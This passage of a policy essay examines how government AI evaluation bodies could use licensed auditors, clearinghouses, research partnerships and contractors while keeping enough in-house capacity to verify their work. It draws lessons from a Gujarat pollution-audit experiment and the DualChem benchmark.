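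Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together and could not separate their effects, although they found weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Their results come from pollution audits in one Indian state, Gujarat, and the changes may work differently in other kinds of audit. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to rely on licences alone, because Gujarat already licensed its auditors. They needed relevant qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost.

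### Licensed AI auditors and a clearinghouse

*Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reports that by August 2026, state and federal lawmakers were proposing outside auditors for advanced AI models. The draft Great American AI Act would move the US center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee organizations that audit models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. If companies could choose and pay these auditors, the system would closely resemble Gujarat's before the experiment.

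In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose something closer to the reformed system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign auditors to models. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to testing by a single agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence. That is a good reason to spread the work among several organizations, but a president who can influence an agency could probably also influence a federal clearinghouse.

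The weakest part of the plan is that participation is voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its first audit could leave. Plants in Gujarat could not opt out, because the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit and have its water and electricity cut off.

Back-checks would also have to work differently for AI. An audit team in Gujarat could examine up to 15 plants a year. Each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, so a team that audited 15 had a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor that examined only two models a year would have a 36% chance. A public body should therefore repeat some tests from every audit instead of all the tests from a few audits. Repeating an AI test is easier in one way than repeating a pollution reading, because the model does not change if the developer keeps the same version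 available.

Federally funded research centers could evaluate AI without taking developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that several of them, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could check the NSA's assessments of which models have dangerous cyber abilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. They are a promising source of independent expertise, but taxpayers would pay for it, so the government would not save much money.

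### The contracts that already exist

The US center already gets help from outside testers. According to NIST, by March 2026 it had agreements with METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and others that gave it access to private benchmarks and data. Each side contributes something under these research agreements, so they can cost the center much less than hiring a contractor.

The agreement with Scale AI produced its first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale had experts write the questions and others with doctorates review them, then tested about 30 frontier models. The models got about half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even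 when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

This result is useful, and the center might have taken much longer to produce it alone. But a private company controlled the questions, the marking and the first results. Scale sells testing services to companies as well as governments, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Nothing suggests that Scale favored anyone, but the center should be able to show that it didn't, and could do so with very few resources. If a government chemist needed half an hour to check the answer to each question, checking 60 randomly chosen questions would take 30 hours, less than one working week. The center could then rerun the test on two or three models, including one of Meta's.

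A company that holds a private test must also keep it from its other customers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models must not have seen the questions beforehand. The center could check whether any have by writing a few dozen similar questions of its own and looking for models that do much worse on them than on the original test.

The EU AI Office also uses outside evaluators. It chooses and pays them itself, which removes the main conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. The office can now demand access to models on the evaluators' behalf. It still needs to repeat some of their work, because an evaluator who also sells services to developers has a reason to avoid offending them, whoever pays for the test.

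### Sharing the work between governments and agencies

The US center and the UK institute have tested models together since 2024, under a memorandum that covers research and testing. If they split a 40-person-week evaluation evenly and each rechecked a tenth of the other's half, each would spend 22 person-weeks instead of 40. They could also specialize, so that neither would have to employ experts on every kind of weapon.

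Political decisions can disrupt joint testing, as when the White House interrupted British access in September. Joint testing also does not solve problems of access, because both bodies see only what the company lets them see. With Kimi K3, the same hosting arrangements limited them both. The partners also seem to contribute unequally, judging by the vulnerabilities that developers credit to each, so Britain may eventually question what it gets in return.

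A partner abroad can still protect against political pressure at home. If one government stops its testers from publishing, the other can publish the shared results, provided their agreement allows it. Neither body appears to have tried this with a report its partner's government wanted to suppress.

The center can borrow specialists from other US government agencies through TRAINS, the taskforce it leads. An energy department expert may be the only person who can legally judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct. However, these specialists have other jobs, and their agencies can call them back in an emergency. NIST says the taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it works.

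The center can also earn money from federal agencies. IFP points out that federal law lets them buy evaluations from the center, which already has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government buys. Such work would provide income without involving developers. But agencies mostly want to know whether a product suits their needs, so a small center that depended on those contracts could have little time for models the government doesn't plan to buy.

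### What a public body has to do itself

A body that buys tests has to know enough to tell good ones from bad ones. The table gives a rough estimate of the checking a public body would need to do in the earlier example of a 40-person-week evaluation, assuming a contractor does everything except write the conclusions.

| Step | Full work, in person-weeks | Public body's share | What the body does |
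|---|---|---|---|
| Access and setup | 2 | 1 | Confirm that the contractor has the version the company will release |
| Updating tests | 10 | 2 | Decide what counts as dangerous and write some secret tasks |
| Elicitation | 6 | 2 | Try to beat the contractor's best score |
| Running tests | 4 | 1 | Repeat about a quarter of the tests |
| Transcripts and cheating | 8 | 2 | Read a random quarter of what the contractor read |
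| Testing safeguards | 4 | 1 | Try an attack the contractor did not use |
| Expert review | 3 | 1 | Have government specialists judge a sample of answers |
| Report | 3 | 3 | Write the conclusions |
| Total | 40 | 13 | |

With a contractor, the body would need a third as much staff time for each model, or about 13 person-weeks. The contractor would do another 37, so total work would rise from 40 person-weeks to 50. At IFP's figure for the cost of a NIST employee, the contractor's work would cost about $295,000 per model, or around $3.5 million a year for 12 evaluations.

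On a $10 million budget, the US center could pay for those contracts and keep about eight testers instead of 13. They could supply around 350 person-weeks, more than twice the 156 needed to check 12 evaluations. If contractors charged twice as much, as they well might because specialists are scarce, the center could afford only about four testers, who would barely have enough time for the checks.

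Beating a contractor's best score is probably the hardest of these checks to do well and the easiest to forget how to do. Staff who only read other people's reports will gradually forget how to get the best performance from a model, and the methods change within months. A public body should therefore run at least one or two full evaluations a year with its own staff, even if a contractor could do them more cheaply. The FAA had access to Boeing's engineers and still missed the flaw in the 737 MAX, partly because too few of its own people knew the aircraft well enough to ask about it.
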